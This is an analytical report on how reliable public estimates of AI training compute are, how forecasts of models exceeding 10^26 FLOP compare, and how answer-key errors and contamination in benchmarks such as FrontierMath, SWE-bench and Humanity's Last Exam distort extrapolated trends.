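The list is also old. Epoch AI dates the count to June 2025 and notes that developers announced roughly two such models a month during 2024. At that pace they would have announced another 32 by October 2026, about as many as the list contains.

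Using the labels as error bands, about 19 of the 25 listed models with compute values would be expected to exceed the threshold, six fewer than the list counts. The 22 models outside the list would add about seven if each had a 31% chance of exceeding it, and the eight listed models without values would add about six if each had an 80% chance. The total would be 32, almost the same as the simple count, because the models wrongly included and wrongly excluded roughly cancel out.

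Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out at 10^26 FLOP. Two of the 25 models have estimates above that threshold, but the 25 models' probabilities of exceeding it add up to 4.6. Many more models have estimates slightly below 10^26 than above it, so errors are more likely to leave a model out of the count than to add one wrongly.

The figure of 4.6 is probably too high, because some precision labels imply a wider range than the evidence supports. For example, Epoch AI estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but the model's low-precision label implies a 22% chance that it is above 10^26. Where an entry gives its own range, a forecaster should use that instead of the label.

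The sum of 19 is correct on average even when the errors are correlated. Its 90% range would be about 16 to 22 if the errors were independent, but the real range is wider because the estimates Epoch AI made from the same curves will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Checking GPT-4.5

The list gives GPT-4.5 a value of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores. In its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI approached the same model through its hardware. It estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, where each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. It used these figures to estimate a cost, but they convert easily to FLOP. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and a utilization of 40%, the low ends give:

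40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The high ends give 5.7 × 10^26. The hardware estimate is therefore between two and nine times the listed value of 6.4 × 10^25. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, utilization would have to be about 21%, well below the usual range, to match the listed value.

The cost supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI used $200 million as an illustrative cost for pre-training GPT-4.5, but suggested in a footnote that the real cost was closer to Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 an hour, $200 million rents 100 million H100-hours, or 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the same speed and utilization.

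These figures are also uncertain, because they depend on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, an outside estimate of the cluster and a guess at when training began. OpenAI may also have used only part of the cluster, or lost time to restarts. Still, the hardware is more direct evidence of compute than test scores are, and relying on it would raise the simple count of models above 10^26 from two to three. The two estimates don't formally conflict, since a tenfold band around 6.4 × 10^25 reaches 6.4 × 10^26, but a forecaster who copied only the central value would not see that overlap.

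### Compute inferred from scores

When an analyst estimates missing compute values from benchmark scores, those values can make the relationship between training compute and scores look stronger without adding any evidence for it. For example, if an analyst had filled in half of the compute values in a table this way, a researcher who plotted score against compute would find those points close to a smooth curve because the analyst had used a curve to place them.

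Epoch AI says to exclude compute estimates based on benchmark scores from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute. Its database has a field for the estimation method that makes them easy to filter out, but the field may not identify all of them. Benchmark scores contributed to the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, alongside hardware details, and were the reason for raising the Inflection-2.5 estimate to the threshold. Anyone who needs a sample without such estimates should also read the notes for individual entries.

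Changing the benchmark doesn't fully solve the problem. If a forecaster estimates models' training compute from their MMLU scores and then uses those estimates to predict results on a coding test, she is mostly showing that models good at MMLU are also good at coding. That may be true and useful, but it doesn't help much in predicting what another tenfold increase in compute would do.

Estimates from scores are still fine for other purposes, such as a rough count of models above a threshold.

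### Why the missing values are not random

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run of their main model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney, a group that probably includes the developers of the models that used the most compute, earned no points on any of the nine compute questions.

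Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see compute as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep it secret. This is their interpretation, because the companies mostly explained why they did not take part in the index, not why they withheld compute figures. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that serves businesses. The third reason is hard to accept because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all serve businesses. Anthropic and Google justify some of their secrecy on security grounds.

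The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the assessment changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, made several others stricter, and wrote the reports themselves for six companies that didn't submit one. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of growing secrecy, because it disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025.

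In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models from Epoch AI's database to see whether outsiders could estimate their environmental impact. Disclosure rose between 2019 and 2022 and then fell, and by early 2025 most new models came with no usable information. These trends are only a rough guide to compute disclosure, because Luccioni and colleagues also gave credit for releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters).

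Open-weight developers don't disclose much about compute either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases. Developers stated the size of the training data for 37 of them, but only two releases met the standard for disclosing final training compute. From one release to the next, a compute disclosure disappeared in ten cases and appeared in six. Some developers gave chip-hours without saying which stage of training they covered. Outsiders can still usually estimate an open model's compute from the product of its parameter count and its number of training tokens.

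Whether a compute value is missing depends on who made the model, how large it is and when it came out. A forecaster who ignores this can badly miscount large models. For example, there might be 20 open models with known compute, two of them above 10^26 FLOP, and five closed models with unknown compute, four of them above that threshold. The known values give a count of two, and scaling up for the missing fifth of the models gives 2.5, but the true count is six. It would be better to treat closed models as a separate group and estimate each one's probability of exceeding the threshold from what is known about its developer's chips and spending.

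### An audit of 62 systems

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. Costa collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 open-weight. He wanted to relate training compute to time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

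Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had one, but none had a METR horizon. Costa's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Compute estimate | No compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon | 7 | 19 |
| No METR horizon | 36 | 0 |

Only seven systems appeared in both records, so Costa could fit a line to them but could not tell whether compute, better algorithms, better data or different testing had caused the improvement.

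Costa chose systems largely because they had the records he needed, so every one has a compute estimate, a METR horizon or both, which explains the zero in the table. All but one of the closed systems have a METR horizon, so the 19 out of 27 is close to the share of METR-tested closed models without compute estimates. The share among all closed models may be quite different. Adding more closed models whose developers reported their compute, as Inflection did for Inflection-2, would lower the sample's share. Costa calls the sample curated, lists four systems he knows it omits, and warns against reading its percentages as estimates for the whole field.

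The selection also affects Costa's finding that most of the evidence comes from one source. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. But Costa recorded METR horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and 52 is exactly twice the number of systems with those horizons (26), so he seems to have counted each system twice. If each counted once, METR would still be the main source, but its share would fall to 26 of 45, or 58%.

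Costa also checked whether results hold when the test changes. For seven systems that METR measured with both versions of its task set, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The 95% interval runs from just over 2 to 2.6, so joining the two series without an adjustment could exaggerate growth. When he compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, whether the results held depended on the mathematical scale he used. Both comparisons are too small to settle much. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, and he had seven for METR and six for MMLU.

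He thinks people can still forecast AI progress if they state which version of a test they used, how many systems have both of the measurements they want to relate, and how they handled missing measurements. The sampling problems don't undermine that advice. But secrecy is probably only part of the reason so many closed systems have no compute value. Epoch AI also chose not to estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores, and a different analyst might have filled some of the gaps with poor estimates.

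Filling in the missing compute values that way would not help Costa's analysis. Epoch AI gives compute values for nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on its list, but only those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly come from hardware or cost. The other seven appear to rest on benchmark scores, either directly or through comparisons with models whose values do. Costa took his compute values mainly from Epoch AI, so some of the values for his seven overlapping systems may also rest on benchmark scores, and removing those systems would leave even fewer.

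## Forecasting how many models will pass a compute threshold

Two forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP came out about five weeks apart in spring 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted 81 by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI predicted over 200 by the start of 2030.

Both forecasts used Epoch AI's list of notable models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasts from separate lists. However, they used very different methods to get from the data to a count.

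### Two ways to get a count

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute that the world uses for AI and divide it among models. They had two growth rates to choose from. Training compute in the notable models data grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast that Romeo Dean wrote for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had compute for AI growing 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which they admit is subjective:

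0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 = 4.1

They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and running models for users. They also assume that the largest model of the year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022.

The last parameter is the allocation gradient, k, which controls how training compute divides between large and small models. The share that goes to models up to a given size is:

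share = (size / size of the largest model)^k

If k is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest size get 10% of the compute, and larger models get the rest. A lower k means a larger share for small models. Values for past years fell between 0.9 and 1.1, so Kumar and Manning draw k from that range.

Suppose developers spend 10^27 FLOP in a year on training models for release, the largest model takes 20%, and k is 1.

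1. The largest model uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
2. Models between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP share 90% of the compute, or 9 × 10^26.
3. A typical model in that range uses 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP (the geometric mean of the two ends), so there are about 14 of them.
4. If their sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about four exceed 10^26 FLOP.

If the largest model took only 5% of the compute, about 57 models would be within a factor of ten of it, but none would exceed 10^26 FLOP because the largest would use 5 × 10^25. A low share therefore means many more models above a threshold only once the largest runs are well past it. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train very large models, so they assign higher probabilities to low shares for 2025 to 2028. When they instead treat every share from 5% to 50% as equally likely, their median forecast for the end of 2028 falls from 81 to 68.

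Epoch AI begins with the largest training run and treats the number of models as an input. Three of its six inputs determine the largest run's compute: what the developer spends on hardware, how much computing speed a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. At the start of 2025, for example, $3 billion would have bought about 83,000 H100s at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. Running at half their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, not far below the estimate for Grok-3.

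The other inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the distribution of compute across models since 2010. The simulation draws each year's models from that distribution, adjusted to match the number near the top, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

Epoch AI varies three of the inputs to create three scenarios:

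| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario is meant to continue past trends, including threefold annual growth in spending on the largest run. At that rate, $3 billion would grow to about $730 billion in five years, but the scenario's figure for 2030 is $200 billion. Epoch AI had lowered it from about $300 billion after calculating that the earlier version would need too much electricity, so the median is partly a judgement about power supply. This probably matters little for the count of models above 10^26, because an average notable model would reach that level by 2030.

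### How far apart the forecasts are

Kumar and Manning give totals for the end of each year, and Epoch AI gives them for the start of the next, so the dates match.

| End of | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median scenario | Epoch AI: outer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | about 10 | – |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 | about 10 and 80 |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | about 80 | – |
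| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – | – |
| 2029 | – | 235 | 61 and 528 |

The forecasts are close for 2025 and 2026, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Each of Kumar and Manning's intervals contains 90% of the results from 1,000 runs of their simulation with different parameter values. Epoch AI, however, describes its outer scenarios as plausible extremes and gives them no probabilities, so its range of 61 to 528 is not a 90% interval.

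In Epoch AI's forecast, the number of models above 10^26 depends at first mainly on how many developers train models close to the largest size. By 2030 that hardly matters, and the total number of notable models and the spread of compute among them matter more. The spread varies a lot from year to year, and using the 2010 spread instead of the 2017 one can change the count by up to a factor of two.

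Regulators would have to adjust either forecast before using it to plan their work. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, and that its rules for general-purpose AI may not cover video generators. But the rules could also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. Epoch AI cites EU guidelines under which a modified model counts as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, but its forecast leaves such models out.

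### Correcting for missing models

Kumar and Manning fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because the data for that year had noticeably few small models. This was sensible, although the 2023 data was also incomplete and kept growing into 2026.

They still needed a starting level for 2024, so they set that year's largest model to GPT-4o, using Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was based on benchmark scores. Their simulation then gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, against 24 on Epoch AI's list at the time. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is accurate, because they had fixed the size of the largest model to fit the data.

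Leaving out the latest year doesn't help with small models that never become notable. To allow for those, Kumar and Manning also ran the simulation with k between 0.5 and 0.7. This raised their median for models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 from 81 to 113, and for models above 10^25 from 165 to 359. But it lowered the 10^26 count for the end of 2025 from seven to five, because it took compute away from the largest models at a time when only they could reach the threshold. (They also published results for k between 0.7 and 0.9. These are identical in every digit to the results of a different test, on the share of compute used for training, so they look like a copying error.)

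Lowering k doesn't correct the largest model's share, which is also calculated from the inventory. If an inventory misses half the training compute in a year, a model that appears to have used 20% actually used 10%, and about twice as many models belong near the top. The actual error is probably smaller, since inventories best cover the largest models, which use most of the compute.

The yearly number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI was unsure how to interpret this, so its scenarios use different growth assumptions. In the aggressive scenario, the whole fall is due to reporting lag and the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021 continues. The median scenario uses 18% annual growth, the average since 2010 with the recent years included. In the conservative scenario, the yearly number rises by three or four models each year. This linear growth fits the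 data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, but exponential growth fits better if the data starts in 2000, which is one reason Epoch AI used it for the median.

The forecast depends heavily on how the counts for a few recent years are interpreted. By 2030, the straight line gives 68 new notable models a year and the most optimistic interpretation gives 310. This approach can't show which is more accurate, but later snapshots of the database could. If the counts for 2022 to 2024 keep rising as missing models are added, that would support the optimistic interpretation.

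Epoch AI also tested whether leaving out models with undisclosed compute made much difference. In 2023 there were 70 notable base models, of which 44 had a compute estimate. Since 2010, the total had grown by 12% a year and the number with estimates by 18%. If both trends continued, there would be 88 notable base models in 2025, 61 of them with estimates, and 155 in 2030, 140 of them with estimates. Epoch AI considers this gap small compared with the differences between its scenarios.

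The gap closes only because the test assumes that the share of models with a compute estimate rises from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030. After about 2032, the same projections would give more models with known compute than models in total, which is impossible. Disclosure has been getting worse. If the share stayed at 63%, only 97 of the 155 models in 2030 would have an estimate, and it would matter a good deal which group the forecaster had counted.

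### Testing the forecasts on past years

Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the data, a procedure they call retrodiction. In 2023, for example, there were 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the simulation gave a median of 54 with an interval from 36 to 128. All 24 counts they checked fell within their 90% intervals. They call this "considerable evidence" that their intervals for future years will hold too.

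The retrodiction is weaker evidence than a test of prediction would be, because the researchers chose the simulation's parameters using data from 2017 to 2023. They set the top of the range for the largest model's share to accommodate GPT-3's 46% in 2020, and chose the bottom with Minerva's 15% in 2022 in mind. A forecaster at the start of 2020 would have known neither number. The retrodiction shows that the simulation can reproduce years whose data informed its parameters. To test prediction, they would have had to choose the parameters from data up to 2019 and not change them afterwards.

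About two of 24 values should fall outside well-calibrated 90% intervals, so a perfect record may also mean that the intervals are too wide. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the checks overlap (a model above 10^25 is also above 10^24) and four of them compare zero with zero.

The historical counts also depend on definitions. Kumar and Manning count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and their simulation gives an interval of zero to four. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists five, which is outside that interval. The counts differ at least partly because Kumar and Manning used only notable models and removed the AlphaGo family, a series of game-playing systems, as outliers.

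Epoch AI ran a test that was closer to a real forecast. It fitted trends to models published up to a cutoff year and used them to predict how many new models would exceed each of four compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models with a 2022 cutoff and 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff. Epoch AI takes this as some assurance that its predictions up to 2030 are roughly right.

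However, Epoch AI split its 2025 database by publication date instead of using the database as it stood in 2022 or 2019. The data "up to 2022" therefore included models from 2021 and 2022 that staff added later. A forecaster working at the end of 2022 would have had fewer recent models and might have seen a slower trend. The later additions probably make the method look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Epoch AI had a year-old snapshot of the database but used it only as evidence of reporting lag.

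The 2024 counts that Epoch AI tried to predict were also incomplete. Suppose the method predicted 30 new models and the database had 25, so the prediction was five too high. If staff later found ten more models, the prediction would be five too low. If the method had predicted 20, the same additions would increase the error from five to 15. Since Epoch AI reports only the average size of the errors, readers can't tell whether later additions would increase or reduce them.

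The test also used a simpler method than the forecast, because Epoch AI extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from hardware spending. An error of five models also has to be judged against the total count, and would be a quarter of the roughly 20 models that passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

A proper backtest would use three copies of the database: one from 2022 to fit the trend, one from early 2025 to see how accurate the forecast first appeared, and a much later one to score it. Copies can differ a lot. In October 2024, Epoch AI knew of 221 models that had exceeded 10^23 FLOP or probably had. Seven months later it knew of at least 324. Some of the additional models were new releases and others were older models added late, and separating the two would require dated copies of the database.

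### Comparing the forecasts with present counts

The data isn't good enough to score the forecasts for the end of 2025, even though that date has passed. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two models above 10^26 FLOP. A later summary, in a copy from September 2026, adds Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and describes as the largest known training run. That makes three models, or four if GPT-4.5's hardware is a better guide to its training compute than its benchmark scores are.

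The known count of three models is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's prediction of ten. But three is a minimum, and the true number could be four or 14. A minimum can only show that a forecast was too low, as a known count of 15 would have done for both forecasts.

The models in this small count have changed. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning wrote that two models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The current list also has two, but one is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic didn't release until May. One of Kumar and Manning's two was therefore a different model, probably GPT-4.5, which is now listed at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

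No better data are available for 2026. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count systems above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and warns that the 2026 figures are incomplete. They were last updated in March. Most of the prominent models released since then come from companies that don't publish their training compute, so the prediction of 24 models by the end of 2026 may be impossible to check even after the year is over.

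Epoch AI's list had 33 models above the 10^25 threshold in June 2025. If releases continued at the 2024 pace of two a month, the total would have reached 45 by the end of the year, matching Kumar and Manning's median. This comparison is rough because nobody has counted the models released in the second half of 2025.

The growth rate of compute is easier to check. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Total capacity can't keep growing faster than that for long unless chip sales speed up. Over four years, Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 280, compared with 39 for 2.5-fold growth.

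Kumar and Manning tested a slower rate by giving Dean's forecast 90% of the weight, which lowers growth to about 3.7-fold a year and the median for the end of 2028 to 64 models. None of their published tests goes as low as 2.5-fold. Developers could make up some of the difference by using their chips more efficiently or moving more of them to training. Still, on this evidence, 81 looks more likely to be too high than too low.

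### GPT-5 and the largest training run

Both forecasts assume that the largest training run keeps growing, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that this broke OpenAI's pattern of increasing compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. A 100-fold increase over GPT-4 would have brought GPT-5 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

The reason was that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to reason step by step. With new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. OpenAI didn't have time for the experiments and data collection needed to apply these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5,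 because Anthropic was ahead on coding and customers were waiting.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which would put them below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Over the same period, the compute of the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold in total. These trends differ because the models that use the most compute aren't always the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

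If most of the best models were below 6 × 10^25 FLOP, secrecy can't be the only reason that so few models are known to have passed 10^26 in 2025. The forecasts of seven and ten may have been too high, though many of the compute estimates behind this argument are uncertain.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast (tenfold every four months, by one estimate) that it would soon make up a large part of the total. After that, better models would again need much larger runs, so Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also argues that the race to scale up pre-training isn't over, despite GPT-4.5's disappointing reception.

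If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, 12 times the largest known run. Either growth has slowed or developers have trained much larger models without publishing the compute, and the public data can't show which. In November, Epoch AI (2026) still put the growth rate for frontier language models at fivefold a year, but that is an average since 2020 and would take a while to show a recent slowdown.

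If the largest training run stopped growing, the two forecasts would change in different ways. In Epoch AI's simulation, every model's size depends on the largest run, so all the counts above 10^26 FLOP would fall. In Kumar and Manning's, total training compute would keep growing, and the largest model would take a smaller share of it. If total compute grew fourfold while the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, there would be about four times as many models close to that size.

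Developers may instead have put the extra compute into experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as its new flagship model used less training compute than the last. A March 2026 analysis by Denain and Wu, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending, with new evidence from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Companies also use a lot of compute to serve customers, so Kumar and Manning's 40% share for training released models may be too high. A lower share would make every model in their simulation smaller, so the number passing a threshold would rise later.

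### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, and both forecasts include a warning to regulators about this. Kumar and Manning also consider thresholds set relative to the compute of the largest model so far. For example, a regulator could announce every three months that new models with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute must meet extra reporting requirements.

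They predict a median of 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together run from six to 35. With a stricter cutoff of about a third of the largest model's compute, the median is six to eight. A regulator could plan staffing more easily around these numbers than around a total that rises from seven to 81.

The stability comes from the design of the simulation. In the worked example, doubling total training compute would double both the compute available near the top and the size of the models there, so there would still be about 14 of them. Only k and the largest model's share affect the count, and Kumar and Manning draw both from the same ranges every year. Real counts varied more, with seven models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11 in the next three years. Epoch AI's scenarios, which use the same factor of ten, range from three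 to 56 models in 2030.

A relative threshold depends less on old data. A cumulative count of models above 10^26 FLOP carries forward every past omission, whereas a count of this year's largest models starts from zero and covers the models that inventories track best. But the relative cutoff depends entirely on the compute estimate for one model.

The largest model on Epoch AI's list is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Six listed models, including Grok-3, meet a cutoff of one-tenth of that. Epoch AI allows for an error of about a factor of three even in its better estimates. If Grok-3 had used a third as much compute, the cutoff would drop to 1.5 × 10^25 and 19 models would meet it. If it had used three times as much, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would. The fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers two models in all three cases.

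The problem is worse when the largest model is secret. If a developer has trained a model with 6 × 10^27 FLOP, as the fivefold trend implies, the cutoff should be 6 × 10^26, and no model with a public estimate would reach it. A regulator could set the cutoff correctly if it could require developers to report their compute, but a forecaster working from public data could not.

Ranking models by training compute avoids some of this dependence, because the largest model's exact compute doesn't matter as long as the order is right. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. In April 2025, it used the top five instead, so anyone comparing frontier counts from different years has to check which rule applied.

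## Checking a benchmark score before extrapolating from it

Developers who keep their training compute secret still publish benchmark scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers had released since 2022. Forecasters therefore have plenty of scores to extrapolate from, but it is harder to tell which are reliable enough to use. Checking the benchmark's tasks first saves work, because there is little point in carefully fitting a curve to scores from a test whose answer key is wrong.

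*BetterBench* (2024) set out criteria for judging how well a benchmark is designed. Since then, several teams have checked individual tasks and found many errors.

### Are the tasks and answers right?

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changelog lists 135 corrections and 12 deletions among the original 350 problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and deleted seven.

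The new version of FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's posts. The old scores were therefore probably good enough for choosing between two models, but a forecast extrapolated from them would have started too low.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and tests that it can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks were flawed. This rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and tasks that reject correct fixes are more likely to be in that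 group. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. Nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. Their tests presumably accept correct fixes, since o3 kept passing them, but they may also accept some incorrect ones.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One task's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

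If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The gain may have been small because models were running out of tasks that anyone could pass, rather than because their coding was improving slowly. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were invalid, which would have left much more room for scores to rise.

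OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this figure is a share of the whole public set, but it could be too low because only the flagged tasks got a close look.

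Models can pass some of the tasks that the engineers considered broken, so the share of unbroken tasks isn't the maximum score on this benchmark. If none of the 249 broken tasks were passable, no model could exceed 65.9%, but the best had reached 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 105 of them. Some of these passes are explained by tests that check too little and accept incomplete fixes. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. To pass the others, the model must have guessed what the tests required or already had that information.

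### Humanity's Last Exam

Published checks of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, differ on how many answers are wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by HLE's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. The organisers had students solve a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. For biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% when a single reviewer's disagreement was enough to count.

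*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 whose answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a number of load cycles. The official answer uses ten million, but one million is just as standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many of the revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the re-scored results give a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed and about ten points overall, so the changed questions must make up about 26%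 of the text-only set. Most other models' gains imply the same share.

That is well above 15.4%, and the method may explain some of the difference. Zhai and colleagues, who work at the AI developer Alibaba, had several models attempt every question eight times and flagged questions where the models strongly disagreed with the official answer. Experts made the final decisions, but a search focused on such disagreements will tend to find the errors that lowered models' scores and miss those that raised them.

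HLE was likely to collect wrong answer keys because its organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, and a wrong key makes a correct model appear to fail. If 50 of 1,000 submissions had wrong keys and models could solve 80% of the rest, the filter would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones, raising the share with wrong keys from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers then examined the questions that passed the filter, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

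The re-scored results fit this explanation. After correction, all seven models in the results table scored between 43% and 52% on the changed questions, including Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored only 29% on the whole corrected exam. Many of the changed questions were apparently not very hard, and were in the exam because their answer keys were wrong.

### How wrong answers bend a curve

Wrong answer keys change the shape of a trend as well as its starting point. In this invented example, the share of questions the best model can answer correctly follows a smooth S-curve, but 20% of the answer keys are wrong and no model matches a wrong key.

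| Year | Questions the model can answer | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% |

A forecaster who assumes that scores can reach 100%, and fits an S-curve to the first three scores, will predict about 85% for year 3 and 95% for year 4. When the actual scores are 75% and 79%, she'll probably conclude that progress has slowed, although the models are still improving along the same curve as before. To avoid this mistake, she needs an audit of the benchmark, so that she can either set the top of the curve at the share of sound questions or remove the bad ones.

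### Had the model seen the tasks?

A benchmark is contaminated for a given model if the tasks or their solutions were in that model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the project the task came from, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

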